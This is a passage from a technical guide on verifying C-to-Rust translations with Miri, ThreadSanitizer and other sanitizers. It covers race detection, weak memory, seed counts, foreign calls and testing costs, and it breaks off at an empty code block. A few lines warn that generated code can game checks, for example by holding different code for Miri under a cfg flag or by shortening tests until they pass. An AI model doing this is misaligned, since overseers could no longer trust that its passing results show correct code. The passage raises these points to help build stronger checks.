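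- On a read, the last write must be in the reading thread's past. The detector compares the time of the write with the reader's clock entry for the writing thread.
- On a write, the last write must be in the writing thread's past, and so must every read in the read clock. The detector then records the new write and resets the read clock to zero.

A mutex has a clock too. When a thread unlocks the mutex, the detector copies the thread's clock to it. When another thread locks the mutex, the detector merges the mutex's clock into that thread's clock by taking the larger number in each position.

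Suppose A runs `add`, then B runs `add`, and then A prints `total`. In the table, a thread's own entry goes up by one after each unlock, so that its later operations don't count as part of what the lock passed on:

| Step | A's clock | B's clock | Lock's clock | Last write | Reads since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | none | (0, 0) |
| A locks, reads `total` | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | none | (1, 0) |
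| A writes `total` | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | A at 1 | (0, 0) |
| A unlocks | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | A at 1 | (0, 0) |
| B locks | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | A at 1 | (0, 0) |
| B reads `total` | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | A at 1 | (0, 1) |
| B writes `total` | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | B at 1 | (0, 0) |
| B unlocks | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | B at 1 | (0, 0) |
| A reads `total` to print it | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | **data race** | |

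B's read passes because the merge set B's entry for thread A to 1, which covers A's write at time 1. A's last read fails because A's entry for B is still 0, and B wrote at time 1. If A had locked the mutex before printing, a merge would have raised that entry to 1.

The detector also finds the race if A prints before B runs. The unlocked read then leaves (2, 0) in the read clock, while B gets only (1, 0) from the lock, so B's write fails the check. But even with vector clocks, the result depends on the schedule. If B finishes before A starts, A's own call to `add` merges B's clock into A's, which orders B's write before A's later print. That execution has no data race, so a detector correctly reports nothing.

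### How ThreadSanitizer records accesses

TSan runs the program natively, with real threads, and keeps its records in shadow memory. Every aligned group of eight program bytes has room for four records of 32 bits each. LLVM's *tsan_rtl_access.cpp*, the source file for the race check, divides a record like this:

| Bits | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | which of the eight bytes the access touched |
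| 8 | a slot number, which identifies the thread |
| 14 | the thread's time at the access |
| 2 | whether it was a read, and whether it was atomic |

On each access, TSan goes through the existing records for the group:

```text
for each record:
    skip it if the two accesses touch different bytes
    skip it if the same thread made both accesses
    skip it if both are reads, or both are atomic
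    skip it if the current thread's clock covers the record's time
    otherwise report a data race
```

TSan then stores a record of the new access. If all four places are taken, it may overwrite a record that a later check would need. Suppose thread A sets eight one-byte flags that share one group, and the compiler emits a separate write for each. TSan keeps records of only four of the writes. If thread B then reads one of the other flags without synchronization, TSan doesn't report the race. *TSanv3 Shadow*, a set of notes on the tool's design, calls this a severe loss in principle but doubts that such layouts are common. They may be more common in translated C, where programmers often packed status bytes tightly.

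TSan can store at most four accesses, including reads, while Miri keeps a clock with the latest read by every thread. If many threads read a configuration value and one of them later writes it, TSan may already have lost the record of the one unsynchronized reader. TSan also doesn't lock its shadow memory, so two threads that store records at the same moment can overwrite each other's.

*Efficient, Near Complete and Often Sound Hybrid Dynamic Data Race Prediction* (2020) describes the previous version of TSan as a variant of the FastTrack algorithm that runs faster but misses more races because it keeps a limited history. The current version also has a fixed number of clock entries. According to *Efficient Timestamping for Sampling-based Race Detection* (2025), it handles any number of threads by reassigning slots from some threads to others.

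A TSan report gives the source lines of both accesses and, for a global, its name. TSan then changes its records for that address to prevent further reports there. A variable with one report may therefore have several races, so a repaired translation needs another TSan run.

### False reports from fences

A fence is an instruction that orders the memory accesses around it without itself accessing a variable. C code for shared queues and flags often uses fences, and a close translation keeps them:

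```rust
// Thread A
DATA = 42;                              // a static mut
fence(Ordering::Release);
READY.store(true, Ordering::Relaxed);

// Thread B
while !READY.load(Ordering::Relaxed) {}
fence(Ordering::Acquire);
println!("{}", DATA);
```

This code is correct because the two fences and the atomic flag together ensure that A's write to `DATA` happens before B's read. According to Rust's documentation, TSan doesn't support atomic fences or synchronization in inline assembly. It therefore misses this ordering and reports a race on `DATA`. Miri keeps separate clocks for fences and accepts the program.

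The easiest fix is to delete the fences and use a release store to the flag in A and an acquire load of it in B. That is enough synchronization for this program, and TSan supports it. A gate that can't make such changes should use Miri to check race reports from code with fences before rejecting the translation.

TSan recognizes `pthread_mutex_lock` and similar functions because its library intercepts the calls. It can recognize a C library's own atomic operations only if that library is also built with TSan. Without that instrumentation, TSan can report false races, as it can with an uninstrumented standard library. It can also miss real races, because it doesn't record plain memory accesses in uninstrumented code.

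### How Miri varies an execution

Miri interprets all threads on a single real thread and switches between them, so it can choose legal executions that might almost never occur in a native run. The seed determines four kinds of choices.

**Preemption.** At the end of each MIR block, Miri has a 1% chance of switching away from the current thread. If a thread blocks or yields, Miri picks the next one at random. Vector clocks can find many races without a switch at exactly the wrong moment, but other bugs appear only if one happens. Suppose a program atomically loads a counter, adds one, and atomically stores the result. If another thread updates the counter between the load and the store, its update is lost. If three blocks end in that interval, the chance of a switch there is about 3% each time the code runs.

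**Outdated values.** Rust takes its rules for atomics from C++20, and these rules sometimes allow a load to return an outdated value. Miri stores a history of the atomic writes to each location. On a load, it searches backwards through the history for values the rules permit and picks one at random.

Jung and colleagues demonstrate this with two atomic variables, X and Y, both initially 0. One thread stores 1 in X and then in Y. The other loads Y and, if it gets 1, asserts that X is also 1. All accesses use "relaxed" ordering, which doesn't synchronize threads, so the assertion may fail. It failed in around 25% of their runs with different seeds.

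A language model could easily introduce this bug by replacing a C program's global variables with relaxed atomics. That removes the data race and the UB, and TSan reports nothing because it skips pairs of atomic accesses. The tests will usually pass on x86, which keeps stores in order, but the code may fail on ARM. In Miri, the bug shows up only if a test checks the result or the outdated value leads to UB elsewhere.

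`compare_exchange_weak` replaces a value if it equals an expected one, but it may fail even when the two are equal. Code has to handle this, usually by retrying in a loop. Miri makes the operation fail in 80% of the cases where the values are equal. On x86 it never fails in those cases, so a translation that uses the weak version where the C program used a strong one can pass every native test there.

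**Address reuse.** By default, Miri makes a freed heap block's address available for reuse 50% of the time, and tries to reuse such an address for a new block 50% of the time. In 90% of these attempts, it considers only addresses that the allocating thread freed. Reusing an address that another thread freed synchronizes the two threads, which Jung and colleagues warn can hide data races.

This synchronization is partly why Miri doesn't find every race in every run. In another example, one thread writes a `static mut` and a second thread reads it. Miri reports the race in around 90% of executions. In the others, the first thread can finish before the main thread starts the second, and memory reuse can synchronize the first thread with the main thread, so those executions contain no race.

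Miri also reports UB when one thread atomically writes two bytes while another atomically accesses four bytes that include them, without synchronization between the threads. C programs sometimes do this with a union to update half of a status word. TSan does not report it because both accesses are atomic.

### Three bugs that need these choices

Jung and colleagues write that sanitizers can't find any of the last three bugs on their list, because sanitizers don't produce such rare behavior.

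Bug 6 was in `once_cell`, a library for variables that a program sets only once. The library used `compare_exchange_weak` but did not correctly handle a failure when the values were equal. Miri quickly exposed the mistake because it makes such failures frequent.

Bug 7 was a memory leak in the standard library's thread-local storage on Windows. A thread published a key before adding an entry to a list of clean-up functions. Another thread could read the new key but an outdated list, and so fail to free the memory. Miri returned the outdated value, and its leak check reported the leak. A gate that turns off the leak check would have missed this bug.

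Bug 8 was in the standard library's `ReentrantLock`, a lock that the same thread may take several times. On processors without 64-bit atomics, the lock identified its owner by the address of a thread-local variable. After a thread ended, a new one could get the same address. The code then checked the owner before synchronizing with the old thread, so it could read outdated values and cause a data race. To expose the bug, Miri had to reuse the address and return an outdated value in the same run, which happened in about 5% of executions.

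*Dynamic Robustness Verification Against Weak Memory* (2025) gives an example of a race that TSan can miss because it depends on weak memory. Two threads each set their own variable to help protect a critical section, which is code that only one thread at a time should execute. Weak memory can let both threads in at once, but this doesn't happen when the program runs under TSan, so the race inside the critical section never occurs. Old C programs with home-made locks are at risk of this kind of bug.

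### Executions that Miri never produces

Some legal outcomes are impossible in Miri with any seed. Both examples below start with X and Y at 0 and use relaxed atomics.

| Name | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Legal outcome that Miri never produces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load buffering | load X, then store 1 in Y | load Y, then store 1 in X | both loads return 1 |
| 2+2W | store 1 in X, then 2 in Y | store 1 in Y, then 2 in X | X and Y both end as 1 |

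In the first example, each load would have to return a value that the other thread stores only after its own load. Miri can't produce this result because it executes operations one at a time, and a load can't return a value that hasn't been stored yet. Jung and colleagues follow the usual practice of excluding such cycles, because the C++ rules would otherwise permit values that appear out of nowhere, which would make correct programs look wrong.

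In the second example, X can end as 1 only if thread 1 stores to X after thread 2 has finished. Thread 1 then stores 2 in Y last, so Y ends as 2. *C11Tester* (Luo, 2021) presents a race detector for C and C++ that goes further, handling every order of stores that the C++ rules permit.

In *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)*, Jung says he found and fixed two flaws in the core of Miri's weak-memory code while writing the paper. The post also reports that Miri's scheduler has become fully random, so it can find bugs that the earlier fixed rotation of threads did not reach. Results from older versions of Miri are therefore weaker evidence about concurrent code.

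### How many seeds are enough

By default, `cargo miri test` uses only seed 0. The option `-Zmiri-many-seeds` tries seeds 0 to 63, or a range that the user chooses. If a bug appears in a fraction *p* of executions, the chance of missing it with *n* seeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Bug | *p* | Missed with 1 seed | Missed with 16 seeds | Missed with 64 seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race on a `static mut` | 0.9 | 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
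| Relaxed X and Y | 0.25 | 75% | 1% | almost 0 |
| `ReentrantLock` | 0.05 | 95% | 44% | 4% |
| A rarer bug (invented) | 0.001 | 99.9% | 98% | 94% |

If each seed has a 0.1% chance of exposing a bug, it would take almost 3,000 seeds to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. If Miri finds nothing in 64 seeds, that is good evidence only against bugs that each seed has more than roughly a 5% chance of exposing.

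The formula assumes that each seed is an independent draw from the same set of executions. This is reasonable for different seeds, but repeating a seed on an unchanged program normally adds nothing. The formula also applies only to one program with one set of inputs. If the tests never start a second thread, *p* is zero for every data race. The rates of 90% and 25% come from tiny programs written to show the problem, so races in a large translation may be much harder to hit.

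A pipeline that uses a language model to repair reported bugs can also accept a failed repair if it reruns only the seed that exposed the bug. Even an edit that doesn't change the program's behavior can change which random choices Miri makes at which point. With a bug like the one in `ReentrantLock`, an edit that fixes nothing would make a failing seed pass about 95% of the time. The repaired version therefore needs a new run with many seeds. Before the repair, running Miri with `-Zmiri-many-seeds-keep-going` shows what fraction of seeds fail, because the option continues after the first failure. That fraction is an estimate of *p* and can be used to estimate how many seeds the repaired version needs.

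Another option, `-Zmiri-deterministic-concurrency`, turns off most of this random variation. It makes results more stable between versions, but a gate that uses it loses Miri's main advantage on concurrent code.

### Races between tests

Rust's normal test program runs a project's tests in one process, where they share global variables. Some projects instead use `cargo-nextest`, which starts a new process for each test. Jung and colleagues note that `cargo miri test` can detect a race between two tests, while `cargo miri nextest run` can't. TSan can't detect these races either when each test runs in its own process.

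This matters for C libraries that keep their state in globals. The original program may have called the library from only one thread, so a race between two tests doesn't necessarily mean that the translated program has one. If the translated functions are marked `unsafe`, their documentation can require callers to use one thread at a time. But if they are safe, any safe program may call them from two threads, so the race is a defect in the translation. A gate can run the tests both in parallel and one at a time to distinguish races between tests from races within a single test.

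### Exploring every execution with GenMC

A model checker would remove the need to choose seeds. *GenMC* (Kokologiannakis and Vafeiadis) describes one for C and C++ programs that reports data races and failed assertions. GenMC enumerates executions instead of sampling them, and skips any that are equivalent to one it has already explored. Its manual, hosted by MPI-SWS, also documents a mode that accepts a single Rust file directly.

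Miri's developers are working on a mode in which GenMC chooses the executions and Miri checks each one for UB. As of September 2026, it was not ready to use in a gate. Rust's *(WIP) Documentation for Miri-GenMC* warns of several correctness issues and says the mode is not fully implemented. Users have to compile Miri themselves, and `cargo miri test` doesn't work in this mode.

Every loop must also have a limit, or the search never ends. If a thread waits in a loop for a flag, the programmer has to replace the loop with a single load and an instruction to ignore executions where the flag isn't set. Even then, the running time can grow faster than exponentially with the number of threads and how much they interact.

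The combination doesn't cover everything that ordinary Miri does. It requires turning off the aliasing checks, never reuses freed memory, and doesn't explore spurious failures of `compare_exchange_weak`. It would therefore miss bugs 6 and 8, which ordinary Miri found by random choice. It also excludes load buffering. Once it works reliably, it will suit small pieces of code, such as a translated lock or queue, that a short test with two or three threads can exercise.

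## Foreign function calls and system interfaces

Miri can vary thread orders and return outdated values because it executes every step of the program itself. It can't execute a compiled C library this way, because the library is machine code rather than MIR, and machine code works on ordinary memory, which has no record of uninitialized bytes or of a pointer's provenance. When a Rust program calls a C function for which Miri has no replacement, Miri stops with an error such as "unsupported operation: can't call foreign function: bind". The message includes a note that this is probably not a bug in the program. Miri doesn't support inline assembly either.

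Foreign function calls affect translated code more than ordinary Rust. If a pipeline converts one function at a time, the program is partly C until the last step. C2Rust output calls the C library for memory, strings and files, where a Rust programmer would use Rust's standard library. A translated library may also have to keep its C interface so that existing programs, including the original test suite, can still use it.

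Miri can check a Rust program up to the point where it calls C, but it can't start on a C test harness that calls Rust, because `main` is a C function. A Rust test can still call `add_into` in Miri, since the function has a Rust body behind its C-compatible interface. Someone has to rewrite the harness in Rust first, and the rewrite can lose important cases. For example, if it passes every array as a separate `Vec`, it will never make the call `add_into(a, a, n)`, which passes the same array twice.

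C functions can call back into Rust. For example, `qsort` sorts an array by repeatedly calling a comparison function that its caller supplies. If Rust code passes it a comparison function written in Rust, execution moves between the two languages many times. Miri stops at the call to `qsort` unless it has its own implementation of that function.

### What Miri emulates

Most Rust programs also call C indirectly, because the standard library uses the operating system's C functions. Miri therefore has its own versions of the most common ones. Jung and colleagues write that these and other non-Rust operations take up more than a third of Miri's source code.

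| Area | Emulated | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory and process | `malloc`, `free`, `exit`, environment variables, random numbers | most other C libraries |
| Files | opening, reading, writing and closing; on Unix-like systems also listing directories, renaming and deleting | some of the Windows equivalents |
| Communication | pipes and anonymous stream sockets on Unix-like systems; `epoll` and `eventfd` on Linux | network sockets, datagram sockets |
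| Threads | creation, locks, thread-local variables, sleeping, timeouts | |
| Intel vector instructions | SSE to AVX2, parts of the cryptographic extensions | most of AVX-512 |

Miri connects the emulated functions to its other checks. For example, if one thread writes to a pipe and another reads from it, the reader receives the writer's vector clock, so Miri doesn't report a false data race on memory that the pipe synchronizes.

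Miri's developers chose which foreign functions to support based on what Rust programs use. For example, they added `malloc` and `free` because Rust code often uses them to implement its own features. A C function that Rust programmers rarely need, such as `qsort`, is less likely to be supported, even if many of the C programs in a benchmark call it.

Lack of networking is Miri's largest limitation for testing servers. According to its documentation as of the end of August 2026, Miri "currently does not support networking". Its support for `epoll`, which waits for events on many files or sockets at once, is enough to run the core of Tokio, the most widely used library for asynchronous Rust, but a translated web server can't accept a connection under Miri. The server's tests have to pass the request parser a byte buffer or use an anonymous socket pair inside the program.

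By default, Miri isolates the program from the host computer and replaces clocks, environment variables and random numbers with repeatable substitutes. Opening a file normally stops the run, so a translated command-line tool can fail its first test for this reason alone. The option `-Zmiri-disable-isolation` gives the program access to the real files. Miri's isolation isn't a sandbox, according to the documentation, so a pipeline that runs generated code needs a separate one with or without this option.

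Another option, `-Zmiri-isolation-error`, can make some of these operations return a "permission denied" error so that the run continues. The run then tests the program's error handling, not the code that processes the file.

An unsupported call also prevents later tests from running, because Miri can't continue after it. `cargo miri nextest run` avoids this by starting a new Miri process for each test, so it gives a complete list of which tests Miri can run, but it has to recompile the test code each time.

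### How much existing Rust code runs in Miri

Jung and colleagues measured this on the 100,778 libraries with the most recent downloads on crates.io, using a June 2025 version of Miri. They limited each unit or integration test to 60 seconds, and each library to one hour and 8 GiB of memory. Documentation examples ran separately, also with a limit of one hour. The researchers turned off the leak check, so a library could leak memory and still count as a success. The experiment took 11 days on a 32-core machine.

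After they removed libraries that didn't build or had no tests, 59,136 were left:

| Outcome | Libraries | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 30,651 | 51.8% |
| Undefined behavior | 4,595 | 7.8% |
| Unsupported operation | 12,853 | 21.7% |
| Documentation examples did not build | 4,629 | 7.8% |
| Timeout | 3,478 | 5.9% |
| Other failure | 2,921 | 4.9% |
| Out of memory or Miri crash | 9 | under 0.1% |

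Each library is counted only once, and UB takes priority over an unsupported operation. A library with UB in one test and a call to an unknown C function in another is counted as having UB, so the share of libraries with at least one unsupported operation may be above 21.7%.

The results look better for individual tests. Of 1,569,485 tests, 70.3% passed, 22.5% failed for any reason and 7.2% timed out. A library doesn't count as a success if one test calls an unsupported function, even if its other 200 tests pass.

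These shares don't apply to translated C, because few Rust libraries call C directly. In *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries*, McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich (2024) found foreign function declarations in only 2.1% of published libraries. Developers who already use Miri can also mark tests for it to skip, and the totals above include only tests that passed, failed or timed out.

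In a closer comparison to a half-finished translation, McCormack and colleagues also ran ordinary Miri on 88,637 tests from libraries that compile some C or C++ code as part of their build. Only 53% passed, and 26% failed because of a foreign call. The pass rate for a half-finished translation may be even lower, since many tests in these libraries never reach the C code. A finished translation that only computes on arrays could have a much higher pass rate.

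### Replacing the C function during tests

The simplest way around an unsupported call is to replace it with a Rust function that only Miri uses. Cargo sets a configuration flag called `miri` when it builds code for Miri, so a program can contain both versions:

```rust
#[cfg(not(miri))]
use ffi::checksum;              // the original C function

#[cfg(miri)]
unsafe fn checksum(p: *const u8, n: usize) -> u32 {
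    let bytes = unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts(p, n) };
    bytes.iter().fold(0, |sum, b| sum.wrapping_add(*b as u32))
}
```

Miri then checks all the Rust code around the call and whether the caller passed a valid pointer and length, but it can't find mistakes that depend on what the real C function does. If that function saves the pointer and writes through it later, the replacement has to do the same or Miri won't detect the resulting UB.

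The flag also lets a generated translation contain different code for Miri than for normal builds. A gate should search for the flag and for attributes that turn off a sanitizer.

### Calling native code from Miri

Miri has an experimental option, `-Zmiri-native-lib`, that loads a compiled C library and calls its functions directly. It works only on Unix-like systems. Miri still interprets the Rust code, while the processor runs the C code at full speed.

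The documentation lists several restrictions that matter for partial translations:

- Arguments and return values must be integers or pointers. A C function that takes a `double` doesn't qualify.
- C code can access memory that Rust allocated, but Rust can't access memory that C allocated.
- C code must not leave a thread running in the background that accesses Rust's memory after the call has returned.

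Many C libraries return a pointer to a struct that the caller only passes back to the library. This can work because the Rust code never reads the struct. In a partial translation, the Rust code usually reads the structs it gets from C, because the Rust and C code were one program until recently.

Miri also stops tracking initialization and provenance in memory that it shares with C. McCormack and colleagues describe a library in which a C function set only the first element of an array to zero, and the Rust code then declared the whole array initialized. In native-library mode, Miri could miss this error because it no longer has a reliable record of which elements the C function wrote. It also doesn't report most errors inside the C function.

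A clean result in this mode is therefore weaker evidence than one from ordinary Miri. The mode is still useful when the C part is small and the Rust part has a lot of unsafe code that never shares memory with the C part.

### Interpreting the C code as well

McCormack and colleagues built MiriLLI, which combines Miri with an existing interpreter for LLVM IR. It requires the C source code, because clang has to compile it to LLVM IR. A call from Rust to C then works like this:

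1. MiriLLI finds the C function's LLVM IR and converts the arguments. If a value has a different size on the two sides, it reports UB.
2. The LLVM interpreter runs the function as a new simulated thread, and the Rust thread waits for it to finish.
3. For each memory access in the C function, the LLVM interpreter calls Miri, which performs its usual checks and treats C pointers as raw pointers.
4. MiriLLI converts the return value and the Rust thread continues.

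Calls from C to Rust work the same way in reverse, so callbacks are possible.

LLVM code may read an uninitialized byte just to set one bit in it, which Miri would report as UB, so MiriLLI has two modes. One allows such reads in C code. The other fills all memory that C allocates with zeros and reports any uninitialized reads that remain, so it can detect a C function reading uninitialized Rust memory. Neither mode detects C code reading uninitialized memory that C itself allocated.

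The researchers ran 9,130 tests from 957 libraries. Even with the second interpreter, 61% of the tests ended at an unsupported operation, often a call to a dynamically linked library or inline assembly. Another 19% passed, 10% timed out, 1% failed and 9% had a possible bug. After removing duplicates and investigating by hand, the researchers counted 46 bugs in 37 libraries:

| Kind | Bugs | Example |
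| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | 24 | C writes through a pointer that Rust made from a shared reference |
| Types and initialization | 12 | Rust declares a `size_t` parameter as a 32-bit integer |
| Allocation | 10 | Rust gives a string to C and never frees it |

Only 3 of the 46 bugs needed a fix in the C code. Maintainers had to fix the rest by changing the Rust code or its declarations of C functions. All six libraries with incorrect declarations used handwritten ones. A language model that writes declarations from memory can make the same mistakes, whereas `bindgen` generates declarations from the C header files.

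One bug was in `flate2`, a compression library with more than 130,000 downloads a day. The Rust code kept a C struct called `Stream` in a `Box` and passed a pointer to it to a C setup function, which saved the pointer. Later, the Rust code wrote to the struct through the `Box`, which invalidated the saved pointer under Rust's aliasing rules. The next C function then read through the invalidated pointer. The researchers fixed this by turning the `Box` into a raw pointer at the start and using only that pointer in both the Rust and C code.

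Translators can easily recreate this bug. A `Stream *` that one function allocates and another frees looks like a `Box`, and the line of C that saves a second copy of the pointer may be in a file that the translator never reads.

Tree Borrows is the more practical aliasing model for a program that is still partly C. In 90 tests, the C code broke the Stacked Borrows rules, but 59 of those tests had no Tree Borrows error. In half of the 90, the Stacked Borrows error came from using a pointer to part of an array to access the rest.

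MiriLLI is a research tool based on a compiler from September 2023, and its developers say they didn't intend to make it ready for production. The list of bugs could still guide reviews of the boundary between a pipeline's C and Rust code.

### Checking pointers in machine code

*Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents CapsLock, a system that checks pointers in machine code and so doesn't need the C source code. It uses capabilities, which are pointers that carry information about what memory they may access and whether they may write to it. CapsLock also records which pointer each capability came from.

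Suppose Rust code creates a mutable reference `r` from a pointer `p` and passes `p` to C. If the C function writes through `p`, CapsLock invalidates `r` and reports the next access through it. Its checks resemble Miri's aliasing rules but apply to any machine code. A modified Rust compiler adds instructions where the program converts between references and raw pointers, but the C library needs no changes.

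No processor has CapsLock built in. The prototype runs in QEMU, an emulator, and supports only 64-bit RISC-V programs, so the C library must be available for that architecture. On tests that both tools could run, the prototype took 45.9% as long as Miri on average.

Yu and colleagues collected 86,051 tests from popular libraries and from a random sample of libraries that seemed to call foreign code. Miri reported an unsupported operation in 10,478 of these tests. CapsLock ran them and found eight previously unknown violations, each in a different library. The maintainers had confirmed and fixed five by the time of publication. Three of the eight show how much of the C code a tool has to follow:

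- In `generator`, the mistake was entirely in Rust. Miri never reached it because the test first called `getrlimit`, which returns a system limit. A Rust replacement that returned a fixed number would have been enough.
- In `mozjpeg`, Rust stored a pointer in a struct and C later wrote through it. A tool has to track that write to find the error.
- In `vorbis_rs`, the C code itself saved pointers between several Rust-owned structs and used them in a later call. A tool has to track where C stored each pointer as well as how C used it.

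CapsLock checks less than Miri in other respects. It doesn't track whether a `bool` is valid, and the prototype doesn't protect memory that C code allocates. It also rejected 12 of 4,992 tests that Miri accepted, and the researchers traced these rejections to differences in how the models treat types like `Cell`. A report from CapsLock alone is therefore a reason to look at the code, but not proof that Rust's proposed rules forbid it.

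### BorrowSanitizer

MiriLLI and CapsLock are hard to fit into a normal build. BorrowSanitizer, which McCormack leads, is meant to work like AddressSanitizer. An LLVM pass adds calls to a run-time library, which tracks each pointer's provenance and checks it before memory accesses. Because clang also uses LLVM, the same pass can check C and C++ code.

The Rust Project's *BorrowSanitizer* lists violations of Tree Borrows, accesses outside an allocation, and uses of freed memory as the errors the tool should find. It does not list invalid values or uninitialized memory, so Miri and MemorySanitizer would still be needed for those.

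The goals for 2026 are ambitious:

- complete the retag instructions in the Rust compiler
- match Miri's ability to detect aliasing errors, including in code with atomics
- test the tool automatically on many libraries and measure its speed
- make all its parts available in Rust's nightly releases

The BorrowSanitizer prototype was still incomplete in January, and the Rust Project's acceptance of this plan doesn't show that the developers have since reached the goals. A gate shouldn't depend on BorrowSanitizer until the tool can reproduce known errors, such as the one in `flate2`, in the pipeline's own build.

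### C code under the sanitizers

The standard sanitizers can run C code because the whole program is native. What they check depends on how the pipeline compiled the C code. If it used clang with `-fsanitize=address`, `-fsanitize=memory` or `-fsanitize=thread`, the C code gets the same kind of checks as the Rust code.

| Sanitizer | C code compiled with it | C code compiled without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
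| AddressSanitizer | checks C's memory accesses and adds redzones to its stack and global variables | misses most bad accesses in C, but still checks Rust's accesses to C's heap blocks |
| MemorySanitizer | tracks initialization through C functions | can treat data that C wrote as uninitialized and report false errors |
| ThreadSanitizer | records C's accesses and atomic operations | misses races in C and can report false ones if C synchronizes with its own atomics |

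Suppose a C function writes one element past the end of an array that Rust allocated on the heap. If the pipeline compiled the function with AddressSanitizer, the report gives the line of C code. Otherwise the function writes into the redzone and the run continues without a report, unless the C code makes the write through a common library function such as `memcpy`. AddressSanitizer replaces `memcpy` with its own version, which checks the whole range even when the caller has no checks.

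A C test harness can also run unchanged. The pipeline builds the translation as a library with AddressSanitizer, then uses clang with the same sanitizer option to compile the harness and link the two. The harness makes the same calls it made to the original C library, including any with overlapping arrays. AddressSanitizer doesn't report the overlap itself, so those calls are worth copying into a Rust test for Miri.

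McCormack and colleagues recommend sanitizers or Valgrind for programs that depend on foreign code. Valgrind can check a C library that exists only as a compiled file, because it adds its checks to the machine code while the program runs and needs neither the C nor the Rust to be recompiled. According to Jung and colleagues, it generally finds fewer bugs than the sanitizers and typically slows a program down by a factor of 20 to 50. For a library available only in compiled form, it is still a better choice than MemorySanitizer, whose false reports would be hard to tell from real ones.

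Memory that crosses the boundary is a reason to keep Miri even when the sanitizers can run everything. A translator may replace a call to `free` with a `Box` but leave the original `malloc` in place:

```rust
let p = libc::malloc(size_of::<Node>()) as *mut Node;
p.write(Node::new());
drop(Box::from_raw(p));
```

Rust doesn't allow a program to free C memory with Rust's allocator. On Linux this usually works anyway, because Rust's default allocator calls `malloc` and `free`. AddressSanitizer reports no error because the calls match. Miri keeps the two heaps separate and reports the error. The program could crash if it were later switched to a different Rust allocator, which can take a single line of code.

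## Running time, path coverage and inputs never tried

When Miri can run a translation, it runs thousands of times slower than the processor would. For a memory access that takes the processor one instruction, Miri looks up the allocation and checks bounds, initialization, alignment and aliasing. A gate can therefore test far fewer inputs in Miri than in a sanitizer build in the same time, and neither tool can report an error on an input that nobody tried.

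### How much slower

Jung and colleagues measured Miri's slowdown with a small program that fills an array with the numbers from 0 to *n* and then adds one to each element in a loop. They ran it at eight sizes, from 50,000 to 400,000 elements, both in Miri with default settings, which include Stacked Borrows, and as a native program with all optimizations off. Miri took about 3,000 times as long as the native program at the smallest size and about 7,000 times as long at the largest. One likely reason for the spread is that a short native run consists largely of starting the process, which takes a fixed time and so makes up less of the run as the array grows.

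The other tools are much faster:

| Tool | Slowdown | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AddressSanitizer | typically 2 to 3 times | Xia and colleagues |
| MemorySanitizer | under 10 times | Jung and colleagues |
| ThreadSanitizer | under 10 times | Jung and colleagues |
| Valgrind | typically 20 to 50 times | Jung and colleagues |
| Miri | 3,000 to 7,000 times on the array loop | Jung and colleagues |

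The limit of 10 times is a general statement about all the LLVM sanitizers, not a measurement of each. A gate that uses all three has to run the tests three times, so it should allow up to 30 times the native running time.

The array loop is a poor guide to how long a particular test suite will take in Miri. It does only simple arithmetic and memory accesses, which are the operations that interpretation slows down most. A test that spends most of its time waiting for a file slows down much less. A program that uses eight cores when run natively slows down more, because Miri interprets all its threads on one core.

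Translated C may also be slower in Miri than ordinary Rust. Miri normally stores a simple local variable as a plain value, but moves it into a full allocation when the program takes its address. C functions often return results through pointers to the caller's local variables, and a close translation keeps those pointers. The only reliable way to plan for the running time is to time a few of the translation's own tests.

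Most unit tests do so little work that Miri remains usable. In the crates.io experiment, only 7.2% of the tests exceeded the 60-second limit. At a slowdown of 5,000 times, that limit is equivalent to 12 milliseconds of native running time.

### A time budget

If a translation's tests take 2 seconds natively, they take 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, in Miri at a 5,000-fold slowdown. Under a sanitizer, they take less than 20 seconds.

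The difference matters even more when a gate generates its own inputs. If one input takes 2 milliseconds natively, this is what one core can do in an hour:

| Run | Time per input | Inputs per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native | 2 milliseconds | 1,800,000 |
| Sanitizer, at 10 times | 20 milliseconds | 180,000 |
| Miri, at 5,000 times | 10 seconds | 360 |
| Miri with 64 seeds | 640 seconds | 5 |

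If one random input in 10,000 causes a use after free, AddressSanitizer would run about 18 such inputs in the hour. Miri checks each input more thoroughly, but it would have less than a 4% chance of running at least one. The faster tool is the better choice for an error that both can detect, but AddressSanitizer would not detect overlapping references or an invalid `bool` in any of its 180,000 inputs.

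### Shortening the Miri run

Running tests in parallel can save a lot of time because each Miri process uses only one core. With `cargo miri nextest run`, though, a project with *N* tests compiles its test code *N* + 1 times.

Whether this pays off depends on how long the tests are. Take 200 tests on a machine with 16 cores, where compiling the test code takes one core 15 seconds:

| Time per test in Miri | One process | Parallel processes |
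| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 seconds | 2.8 hours | 14 minutes |
| 0.2 seconds | 55 seconds | 3.4 minutes |

A gate can run the long tests in parallel and the short ones together in a single process, but more cores won't speed up a single test that takes an hour. The option `-Zmiri-report-progress` regularly prints where the program is, which helps distinguish a slow test from one stuck in a loop.

The other common way to save time is to reduce the number of iterations in long tests. The `miri` configuration flag makes this easy:

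```rust
let rounds = if cfg!(miri) { 10 } else { 100_000 };
for i in 0..rounds {
    table.insert(i, i);
}
```

Shortening a loop can remove the part of the test that matters. Suppose `table` is a translated hash table that starts with 64 slots and moves to a larger block of memory when it is three-quarters full. If the translation keeps an old pointer into the first block, the error appears only after the move. Ten insertions are too few to trigger the move, but 50 are enough and take a small fraction of the time that 100,000 would. Whoever shortens a loop should first check the code for such limits. A language model that shortens tests until they fit the time limit may not do this.

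### What coverage does and doesn't show

A dynamic check can't detect undefined behavior in a branch that the tests never enter. Coverage tools can find such branches by recording which lines ran, and this takes little time because the tools work on native builds. Coverage for Miri should count only the tests that finished in Miri, because a test that stops there at an unsupported call after three lines may cover hundreds more in its native run.

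Full line coverage still leaves many executions unchecked. Here is a made-up function from a translated server:

```rust
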